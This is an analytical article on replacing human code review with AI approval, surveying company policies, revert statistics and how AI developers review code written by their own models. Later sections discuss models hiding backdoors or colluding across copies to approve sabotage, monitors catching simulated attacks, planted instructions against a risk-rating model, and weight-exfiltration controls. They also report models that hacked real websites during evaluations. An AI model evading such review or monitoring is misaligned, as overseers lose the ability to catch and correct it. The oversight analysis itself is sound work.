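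| Approved by | Easy changes | Hard changes | Reverts | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 400 | 0 | 4 | 1% |
| People | 100 | 500 | 31 | 5.2% |

The AI appears five times safer, although it is no better at review. Even if AI approval doubled the revert rate for easy changes from 1 to 2 per cent, the AI's rate would still look good. Intercom's comparison of AI and human authors has a similar problem, since engineers may give agents the easier tasks.

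*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published case, a system called RADAR that has reviewed more than 535,000 changes at Meta and merged more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the rate of production incidents. But for most kinds of change, RADAR merges only those that a model predicts are unlikely to cause incidents, so the comparison can't separate the effect of its review from the effect of selecting safer changes.

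Adams and colleagues give an example in which the riskiest 10 per cent of changes include 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. With that tenth left out, the remaining changes would have less than half the average incident rate (40 per cent of the incidents among 90 per cent of the changes), even if nobody reviewed them. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison isn't causal.

Meta later relaxed the limit for some automated changes from the safest 25 per cent to the safest 50 per cent and saw no rise in reverts or incidents. This result is more informative because the AI reviewed somewhat riskier changes, though other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

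Counting reverts also misses most corrections. *10,000 PRs a month is easy*, by the developer-tools company PostHog, counts pull requests by the label at the start of their titles. PostHog merged 1,997 fixes and 9 reverts in June 2026. Many of the fixes were probably for old bugs, but engineers clearly repair code far more often than they undo changes. A revert rate could therefore stay flat while an AI approver let through many small mistakes.

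### The closest comparison so far

According to *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, by the web hosting company Vercel, a language model rates each pull request in the repository as high or low risk. Low-risk changes can merge without human review, but their authors can still ask for it. Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review and 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that received it.

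This is the best evidence here that some changes don't need Ben, but it has two weaknesses. Even if review made no difference, both reverts would have been in the reviewed group about 19 per cent of the time. Authors also chose which changes to have reviewed, so they may have asked for review of the ones that worried them.

People also seem to have used the time they saved to review other changes sooner and more closely. The wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 to 9.0 hours, and the share of reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3 to 27.2 per cent, though the AI's risk warnings may have prompted some of those concerns. Human review still failed once during the trial, when a person approved a change to the site's redirects that the model had rated as high risk, and the change caused an incident.

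A randomised trial would settle whether Ben adds anything on low-risk changes. The AI reviewer would examine every eligible change and keep its verdict hidden. Of the changes the AI approved, the company would merge a random half immediately and send the other half to a person first, so the two groups would be equally risky on average. Over the next three months, the company would count reverts, incidents and later fixes in each group. The people deciding whether a fix corrected a mistake in the original change wouldn't know whether a person had reviewed that change.

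The trial would have to include many code changes, because reverts are rare. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the revert rate from 0.5 to 1 per cent, a company would need about 4,700 changes in each group. At its current pace, Vercel's repository would take about nine months to reach that number. Meta, where RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day, could reach it within a week.

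### Where companies draw the line

Camunda, which makes software for automating business processes, has a written exception to its two-person rule. Its *Monorepo DevOps Team Processes* waives the second person's review of a low-risk pull request if an AI review "has already been conducted". Its examples of low-risk changes are documentation, typos, small changes to internal tools, configuration changes, and straightforward fixes to release processes and the automated jobs that build and test code.

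The wording requires only that an AI review the change, not that it approve it, so read literally it would let Ana merge a change that the AI reviewer had objected to. The list is also permissive, because a configuration change can take effect across a live system at once, and a "fix" to a test job can switch off the tests that the company relies on instead of Ben. Camunda keeps human review for anything that affects production or business logic, but someone has to recognise when a change does.

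A client team of the software consultancy Atomic Object went further, letting an AI approval be enough to merge. *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review* explains that the team agreed people would always review changes to data models and to APIs, the interfaces that other software uses, because these are the hardest to reverse. For other significant changes to the program's logic, the author of the change decides whether to wait for a person. The policy was less than a week old when the developer wrote about it, so there were no results, but the developer worried that the team would learn less from each other's code.

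Three other companies have published detailed limits on AI approval. *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) describes the policy at Ona, which sells the automation it uses. PostHog's *Stop being the code review bottleneck* describes an agent that gives the final approval on about a third of pull requests in the main repository. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) covers Rewind, a data backup company.

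| Account | Changes too large for AI approval | What else always goes to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel | 100 files or more | Files with a code owner, and anything the model rates as high risk |
| Stark, on Ona | 1,000 lines or more | Database migrations, infrastructure, test configuration, login and permission logic, monitoring |
| PostHog | 500 lines or 20 files | Login code, secrets, billing, public APIs and other listed subjects |
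| North, on Rewind | About 10,000 lines | Login and permission code, secrets, encryption, infrastructure, rules about who can approve changes |

The companies largely agree about which kinds of changes are dangerous, but their size limits differ widely. Size is also a poor measure of risk. *Why we got rid of our small-PR rule*, from the incident-response software company Rootly, compares a 3,000-line feature that is switched off for customers with a 12-line change to the index of a database table with 50 million rows. Rootly rates the 12-line change as high risk. It uses risk ratings to decide how closely a human should review a change, not whether a human should review it.

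Airwallex, a payments company, requires human review of every change, including those by AI agents, its engineering director told McClure (2026) in *How These Tech Teams Ship Faster Without Compromising Quality*. By May 2026, the company had merged more than 11,000 agent-written changes under this rule, with about 120 a day in March. So human review doesn't have to stop a company from using agents heavily, though Airwallex gives no figures for how carefully people read the changes or how many defects got through. GitLab's *Operating Principles* is stricter and calls for at least two reviewers for nearly every change in its AI engineering groups.

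### Who decides the tier?

A change's risk tier determines how much review it gets. If Ana can choose the tier for her own change, she can choose whether Ben sees it. For this reason, Ona doesn't let engineers classify their own changes. The Atomic Object team lets authors choose the tier for most of the program's logic, which is reasonable among careful colleagues but offers no protection if someone steals an author's account.

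Vercel leaves most of the decision to a language model. The model is told to quote evidence from the code before rating a change, but the rating defaults to low risk if it finds no evidence of risk. Vercel reports that the model rated 92 per cent of security changes as high risk, so about one in twelve were rated low risk. Some of those may have been harmless, and code owners had to approve any that touched protected files.

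An author can also try to deceive the model. Vercel removes invisible characters that could hide instructions, tests the model against three kinds of planted instruction, and never lets AI approve changes by unknown contributors. It argues that a successful attack could at worst get one low-risk change approved. But an attacker would aim to get a dangerous change rated as low risk, and then only the limit on files and the protected paths could block it.

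Rewind's AI reviewers report problems, and a small conventional program makes the final decision by applying fixed rules to their reports. On protected paths, the rules require a person whatever the AI reviewers conclude. Rewind had AI propose these paths for each repository, and people then checked every list. GitHub's path limits for Copilot work similarly, but Rewind put more effort into choosing the paths.

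Meta also considers where an automated change came from. Many of its AI-written changes come from standard prompts for jobs such as removing unused code. RADAR can merge changes from one of these prompts only if the prompt's earlier changes have caused no incidents for 60 days and few were reverted or rejected by humans. Meta permanently blocks some prompts that have caused incidents. This method works only for repeated tasks, since a one-off request has no record.

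Ona always has a person merge the change, and Rewind does the same when an agent wrote it. This makes someone answerable for the change, but if Ana both requests and merges it, the merge doesn't add a second person.

Framer, which makes a website builder, found a way to involve a second person without asking them to read code. *Cursor's Automated PR approval system at Framer* describes a system in which an AI reviewer can approve very-low-risk changes alone. For changes one step riskier, someone other than the author must first agree to the approach in the company's chat. Under this rule, Ben could point out that the shop promised a customer 15-minute sessions, and the AI would check whether the code works.

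### How would anyone find a wrong classification?

If a risky change is mistakenly rated low-risk, the person who would have noticed the problem never sees it. Vercel puts an "Incorrect?" link beside every rating, and its team adds confirmed mistakes to the model's tests. Authors have good reason to click the link when a rating delays them, but little reason when it lets them skip review. Framer notifies the team after each AI-approved merge, and Meta delays automated merges so that a person can still reject them, but these measures help only if someone looks at the changes.

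Companies discover other mistakes when something breaks. Rewind automatically links incident reports to the AI's verdict on the change involved, to learn which approvals were wrong. It had found none, but it had only two weeks of data. It also reports that people who reviewed the same changes agreed with about 99 per cent of the AI's approvals. That figure may be too high, because reviewers could see the AI's verdict.

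Quick rollback limits the damage only once somebody notices the problem. Rousseau (2026), in *Stop trying to review AI's code faster*, reports that an agent at Rootly switched the wrong feature setting and broke a feature in a test environment for hours before anyone realised. Rollback also can't recover data that has already been sent elsewhere. Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, describes a change at the marketing software company Customer.io that passed its tests but would have sent customers' names and email addresses to an outside service that stored them. The AI reviewer caught the problem and called in a person.

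Regular sampling would find mistakes that haven't broken anything yet. Rewind reads a sample of its AI reviewer's comments every quarter. The shop could go further and have Ben fully review 60 randomly chosen AI-approved changes each month. If 5 per cent of all AI-approved changes should have gone to a person, he would have about a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one of them. If the share were 1 per cent, he would need to review about 300 for the same chance. The shop should therefore add extra changes from near the edge of the low-risk tier, where mistakes are most likely.

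## How do AI developers review code written by their own models?

An AI developer's own model may both write and review code that controls how the company trains its next model, what its monitoring records, or who can copy the weights. If the model approves a bad change, the developer may not be able to undo it, whereas an online shop with an AI reviewer usually could.

Suppose Claude edits the code that scores answers during training and mistakenly makes it reward answers that only look correct. A second copy of Claude misses the mistake and approves the change. The next version of Claude learns from those scores, then takes over both writing and reviewing the code. It may be worse than the old version at noticing this kind of mistake, so one bad review can make later reviews worse.

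A developer also has to consider that a model might do harm on purpose. Two copies of a model could share a hidden goal as well as blind spots, so the reviewing copy might deliberately approve a harmful change written by the other. Testing the reviewer on ordinary bugs wouldn't reveal this. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* considers models that hide backdoors in code to help future misaligned models (ones with harmful goals) or that poison the data used to train future models. Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible".

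Anthropic has said it would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. It would consider sabotage highly plausible if models routinely did such work with very little human oversight, though this would also depend on whether the models had dangerous goals. A developer that cuts back human review therefore needs another way to catch sabotage as well as bugs.

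### Human review at Anthropic in early 2026

In February, before code entered Anthropic's shared codebases, people at the company reviewed the large majority of the nontrivial code used directly to develop models or run its infrastructure, but only some of its research code.

A Claude model also reviewed proposed changes for common errors, obvious security flaws, and mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its actual effects. The check for mismatches is the most useful against sabotage, because a saboteur has to describe a harmful change as something else. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 for these reviews, while its staff mostly worked with Opus 4.6, so the author and reviewer were often different but closely related models.

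Neither review covers code that nobody merges. Researchers can run experiments from their own files, and Anthropic acknowledged that research code reached the main codebase less consistently. It relied more on monitoring its coding agents' actions for research code.

People weren't very good at reviewing Claude Code's actions. Most users let it edit files and run simple commands without asking first. It usually asked before running an unfamiliar command, but Anthropic found that users could miss a harmful command if it looked even superficially relevant to the task. Anthropic thought this was probably because almost every command users saw was harmless, so they stopped being careful. Yu and colleagues' study of habit suggests that people who review pull requests may also become less careful.

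Anthropic therefore had Opus 4.5 check samples of the agents' actions. For more than 90 per cent of employees, it checked at least a tenth of code edits and commands, along with the steps that led to them. In a pilot test, it caught 91 per cent of 187 simulated subtle attacks. It also caught all 37 attacks in a simpler set, 98 per cent of another 46, and all five that Anthropic had made by editing records of real sessions.

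These results are encouraging, and much better than the published results for AI reviewers on deliberately unsafe code. But the monitor could see all of the agent's actions, which a reviewer of a finished pull request may not be able to see. Also, nobody had refined the five realistic attacks by testing them against a monitor first, as a capable attacker would.

The test also covered only the monitor, which was the first step in the review. The monitor raised about 10,000 alerts a week, and a second Claude model discarded the common false alarms. Other Claude software summarised the rest for a researcher, who read the summaries and about 20 full records a week. Anthropic didn't test the model that discarded alerts, so the 91 per cent figure doesn't measure how many attacks would have reached the researcher.

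### Which changes still need a person?

Anthropic has since handed much of its code review to Claude. Claude now writes about 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merges, according to Clinton, and the company reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code". It ranks its codebases by risk and decides which parts to automate. In some codebases, people have to approve changes under a strict process, while in others Claude can approve a change after several narrowly focused agents have examined it.

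Clinton also says that engineers own "final approval". This is hard to reconcile with automated approvals unless owning an approval means being accountable for it, and an engineer can be accountable for a change without having read it.

Anthropic logs every automated approval with the evidence and reasoning behind it. People later check a sample, weighted towards riskier changes. The company also tests whether certain rules always hold, such as that no user can read another's data, and these tests can trigger further human review. Clinton treats the agents as a new type of insider threat, so their approvals, actions and messages to each other go into the system that Anthropic's security team uses to look for suspicious behaviour.

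A new AI reviewer starts in what Clinton calls shadow mode, where it posts comments for people to approve. It gets more authority only after the team has come to trust it. This is sensible because the team can compare its judgement with people's before relying on it.

Checking a sample of changes is harder at Anthropic's current scale. Wang (2026) reports in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the number of changes merged each day in Anthropic's main repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. If Claude had approved all 30,000 and people spent ten minutes checking each change in a random 1 per cent sample, the checks would take about 50 hours a day. Clinton doesn't give the actual sampling rate.

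Sampling also happens after approval. That is good enough for most product code, because the company can still fix the code and improve the reviewer. But if a change affected training, the company may already have trained a model with it by then. Training code should therefore be in the codebases that require human approval beforehand. It may well be, but Clinton doesn't name those codebases.

Claude also influences which projects people review before anyone writes code. Anthropic's security reviewers used to examine the design of each new project. Now a team can approve its own project if Claude rates the launch risk as low enough. If Claude underestimates the risk, the security expert who might have corrected the rating may never see the design.

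### Claude Code's core and its outer layers

Anthropic's most detailed accounts are about Claude Code, its coding agent, which has its own repository. In July 2026, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team explained their review process on stage. Willison (2026) published the transcript in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*.

Code owners manually review every change to the most critical parts of Claude Code. Shihipar gave the system prompt as an example of a file with an owner. Employees at xAI changed this kind of file without review. Claude does the whole review for more and more changes to Claude Code's "outer layers".

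The team took more than six months to get this far. At first, people reviewed everything. When the AI reviewer seemed to be catching every issue in certain files, the team stopped requiring a person for those files. The team added changes that caused incidents to a set of test cases, which it reruns before giving the job to a new model.

Phasing out human review gradually is much better than removing it all at once, but evidence about what the AI misses gets weaker once people stop reviewing. A person who reviews a file can notice something the AI missed. After that review ends, the team learns of a miss mainly when something breaks, which a well-made backdoor is designed to avoid.

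In *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fung, the team's engineering director, leaves style, bugs and tests to Claude but wants human experts to review security-sensitive code and trust boundaries, the points where code handles untrusted users or data. Fung expects this division of work to change as models improve.

Fung also advises engineers who have a question about a change to ask Claude before looking for the author, since Claude helps with every change. This is probably the quickest way to find out what the code does. But Claude can only reconstruct from the records why somebody thought the change was safe. If a person approved it, they could say what they checked.

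By October, the team was using a classifier model to decide whether each change needed approval from two people, one or none. Changes to some file paths always need a person's approval. Any unresolved finding from the AI code review or a separate security review blocks the merge. Wang's team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, "who can be the author".

The team has therefore deliberately given up the two-person rule for most of its changes. Anthropic tells its own customers in *ai in the pr review loop* that separation of duties requires a person to approve each change, and changes in the tier that needs no human approval don't meet that standard.

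Wang argues that asking whether a human read the code is an imprecise substitute for asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it. This is a fair point about honest mistakes, since the best AI reviewers find many bugs that people miss. It is less convincing for an attack through an engineer's account, because no second person has to approve a change that the classifier rates as low risk.

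Claude Code has other protections against a bad change. Anthropic's employees try new features before customers do, and the company releases updates gradually. The change's author and an on-call engineer watch for problems and can quickly switch features off. These protections suit a coding tool, but they wouldn't undo the effects of a faulty training run or bring back stolen weights.

From June to September, the number of merged changes to Claude Code more than doubled, and the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40 per cent. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40 per cent, the team would have reverted about a fifth more changes in total. The lower share is still good news, but as with Intercom's figures, better coding models or a larger number of easy changes could explain it.

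The team also says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). That has always been true of most large codebases, but when Claude both writes and approves a change, perhaps no human has read it.

### Can Claude check Claude?

paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, calls the team's process a good one but objects that every reviewer in it is Claude. In the developer's own logs, a second model had reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed, and it found a serious bug in 29 of them.

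That number is striking, but it comes from one person's work and may include false alarms. There is also no count of how many bugs another review by Claude would have found, which would be the most useful comparison. In CRBugBench, reviews by three different models did no better than three reviews by the same model, so another Claude review might have found some of the 29 bugs too.

The case for using an outside model to catch sabotage is stronger than those results suggest, because a model from another company is less likely to share a hidden goal that came from Claude's training. A benchmark of accidental bugs can't measure this advantage. However, Anthropic would have to either show its most confidential code to a competitor's model or run an open-weight model on its own computers, and the open-weight model would probably be a weaker reviewer.

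Using an older Claude model as the reviewer is a compromise. It keeps the review inside the company, and a fault introduced in the newest model's training wouldn't affect the older one. Anthropic had a similar arrangement in February, when Opus 4.5 was checking work by Opus 4.6. The two models may still share faults that come from common data or methods, and the older model may become easier to fool as the new one becomes more capable.

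### OpenAI's million-line experiment

One team at OpenAI went further than the Claude Code team. In February, Lopopolo (2026) described in *Harness engineering* how three engineers, later seven, spent five months building a product without writing any code by hand. OpenAI's agent Codex wrote about a million lines, including the tests and the rules for running them. The team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and human review was optional.

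A typical change went like this:

1. An engineer described a task, and Codex wrote the code.
2. Codex reviewed its own changes and asked other agents for specific reviews.
3. It responded to their comments and revised the code until every agent reviewer was satisfied.
4. In many cases it then merged the pull request itself.

By the end of the project, Codex could do all of this from one prompt, involving a person only when a decision needed human judgement. Codex therefore decided whether anyone else would be involved in work it had written itself. This fails the test of separate control. Codex also wrote the software tests, so a misunderstanding of the task could affect the code, the tests and the review.

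Revising until every reviewer is satisfied can also let faults through. Each round gives the author another chance to fix a fault, but also another chance to produce a version in which the reviewer doesn't notice it. InfoQ mentions one pull request from the Claude Code team that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

The product was an internal beta used by hundreds of OpenAI employees, some of them daily, and a few outside testers. A bad change could waste their time, but the team could usually fix it soon afterwards. Lopopolo argues that mistakes were easy to correct and waiting caused long delays because agents produced code much faster than people could check it, and that having so few barriers to merging would be irresponsible for a team producing less. But speed alone doesn't make mistakes easy to correct, since a team that merges a hundred changes a day to a payments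 system still can't easily recover money it has sent to the wrong people.

Lopopolo doesn't give a revert rate or defect count, so the experiment shows that a team can work this way but not how well the agents reviewed. Codex did copy poor patterns already in the code, and for a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up. The team then wrote down its standards and had Codex look for violations and propose fixes. A person could review most of these fixes in under a minute. Lopopolo doesn't yet know whether the design of such a codebase will hold together over several years.

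Lopopolo warns against assuming that the results would carry over to other projects without a similar investment in tools and structure. The article covers one team's product, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI reviews training code or safety systems this way. OpenAI runs its Codex reviewer on every internal pull request, but this only means that the reviewer can comment on each one.

*RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that changes per developer at Meta, which also develops AI models, rose by 51 per cent while reviewers' capacity stayed flat. But Meta still has people review the riskier changes that its RADAR system doesn't approve.

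### Two people for access to the weights

Anthropic's clearest two-person rule in the February report governs access to model weights and certain other sensitive resources, rather than code changes. A second employee has to approve each access request, so an AI approval wouldn't satisfy the rule, because Claude isn't an employee.

The rule covers people who ask for access. Someone could try to avoid asking by changing the code that decides who gets access, and code review would have to catch the change. In February, a person would probably have reviewed it. Now, whether a person reviews it depends on whether the access code is in one of the codebases where Anthropic still requires human approval.

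If code review failed, other controls might still stop someone from stealing model weights. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its most sensitive systems, which makes copying several terabytes of weights slow and conspicuous. It also blocks people from writing the weights to storage outside its security perimeter and lets only approved devices log in to the systems that hold them.

But Anthropic says these protections aren't designed to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. A coding agent that works on those systems may have much the same access, so Anthropic can't assume that controls built for outsiders would contain it.

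Anthropic's rule isn't evidence of what other developers do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A study like that would be a good opportunity to ask each company the same questions about who must approve changes to training code, monitoring and access to weights.

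### What can outsiders check?

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists pull request reviews as "blocking interventions", along with weight security and sandboxing (running models in isolated environments). Its other category is monitoring after the fact. Companies need blocking to prevent irreversible damage. But a review blocks only the changes that the reviewer objects to, so the label doesn't show how much protection a review gives.

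In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that the August report covers events up to 15 July. It therefore predates September's volume of 30,000 changes a day and Wang's account of the classifier. The blogger also doubts that Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved. During evaluations, Anthropic's models had internet access that the company hadn't intended, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI.

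METR has reviewed part of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic engaged them before it announced a higher level of access for independent evaluators, so they didn't have that access. They expect future reviews to have different terms.

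The researchers had only the report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's argument made sense but couldn't check a sample of merged changes to see what Claude had approved. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither. METR made some minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

Clinton's article and the February report describe several controls but leave out details that an outsider would need to judge them.

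| Control at Anthropic | What the company describes | What the description leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval of code | Some entire codebases require it | Whether these include all training, monitoring and access code |
| Checks on automated approvals | People review a risk-weighted sample | How large the sample is, and how many approvals turn out to be wrong |
| Shadow mode for new AI reviewers | A reviewer only comments until the team trusts it | How well it has to perform first |
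| Two-person access to weights | A second employee approves each request | Some details, which Anthropic redacted for public safety |

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of the code paths that nobody reads would help attackers. But secrecy also requires the public to trust the company more, and giving evaluators more access doesn't fully solve this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check most of the evidence behind them.

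Code review may be easier to report on than research speed, because outsiders could learn a lot from a few totals. An evaluator could submit harmful changes to a copy of Anthropic's training and monitoring code and publish how many the usual reviewers approved. It could also have a human expert check a random sample of Claude's past approvals and publish how many the expert would have refused. Publishing these numbers would not reveal how Anthropic trains its models.
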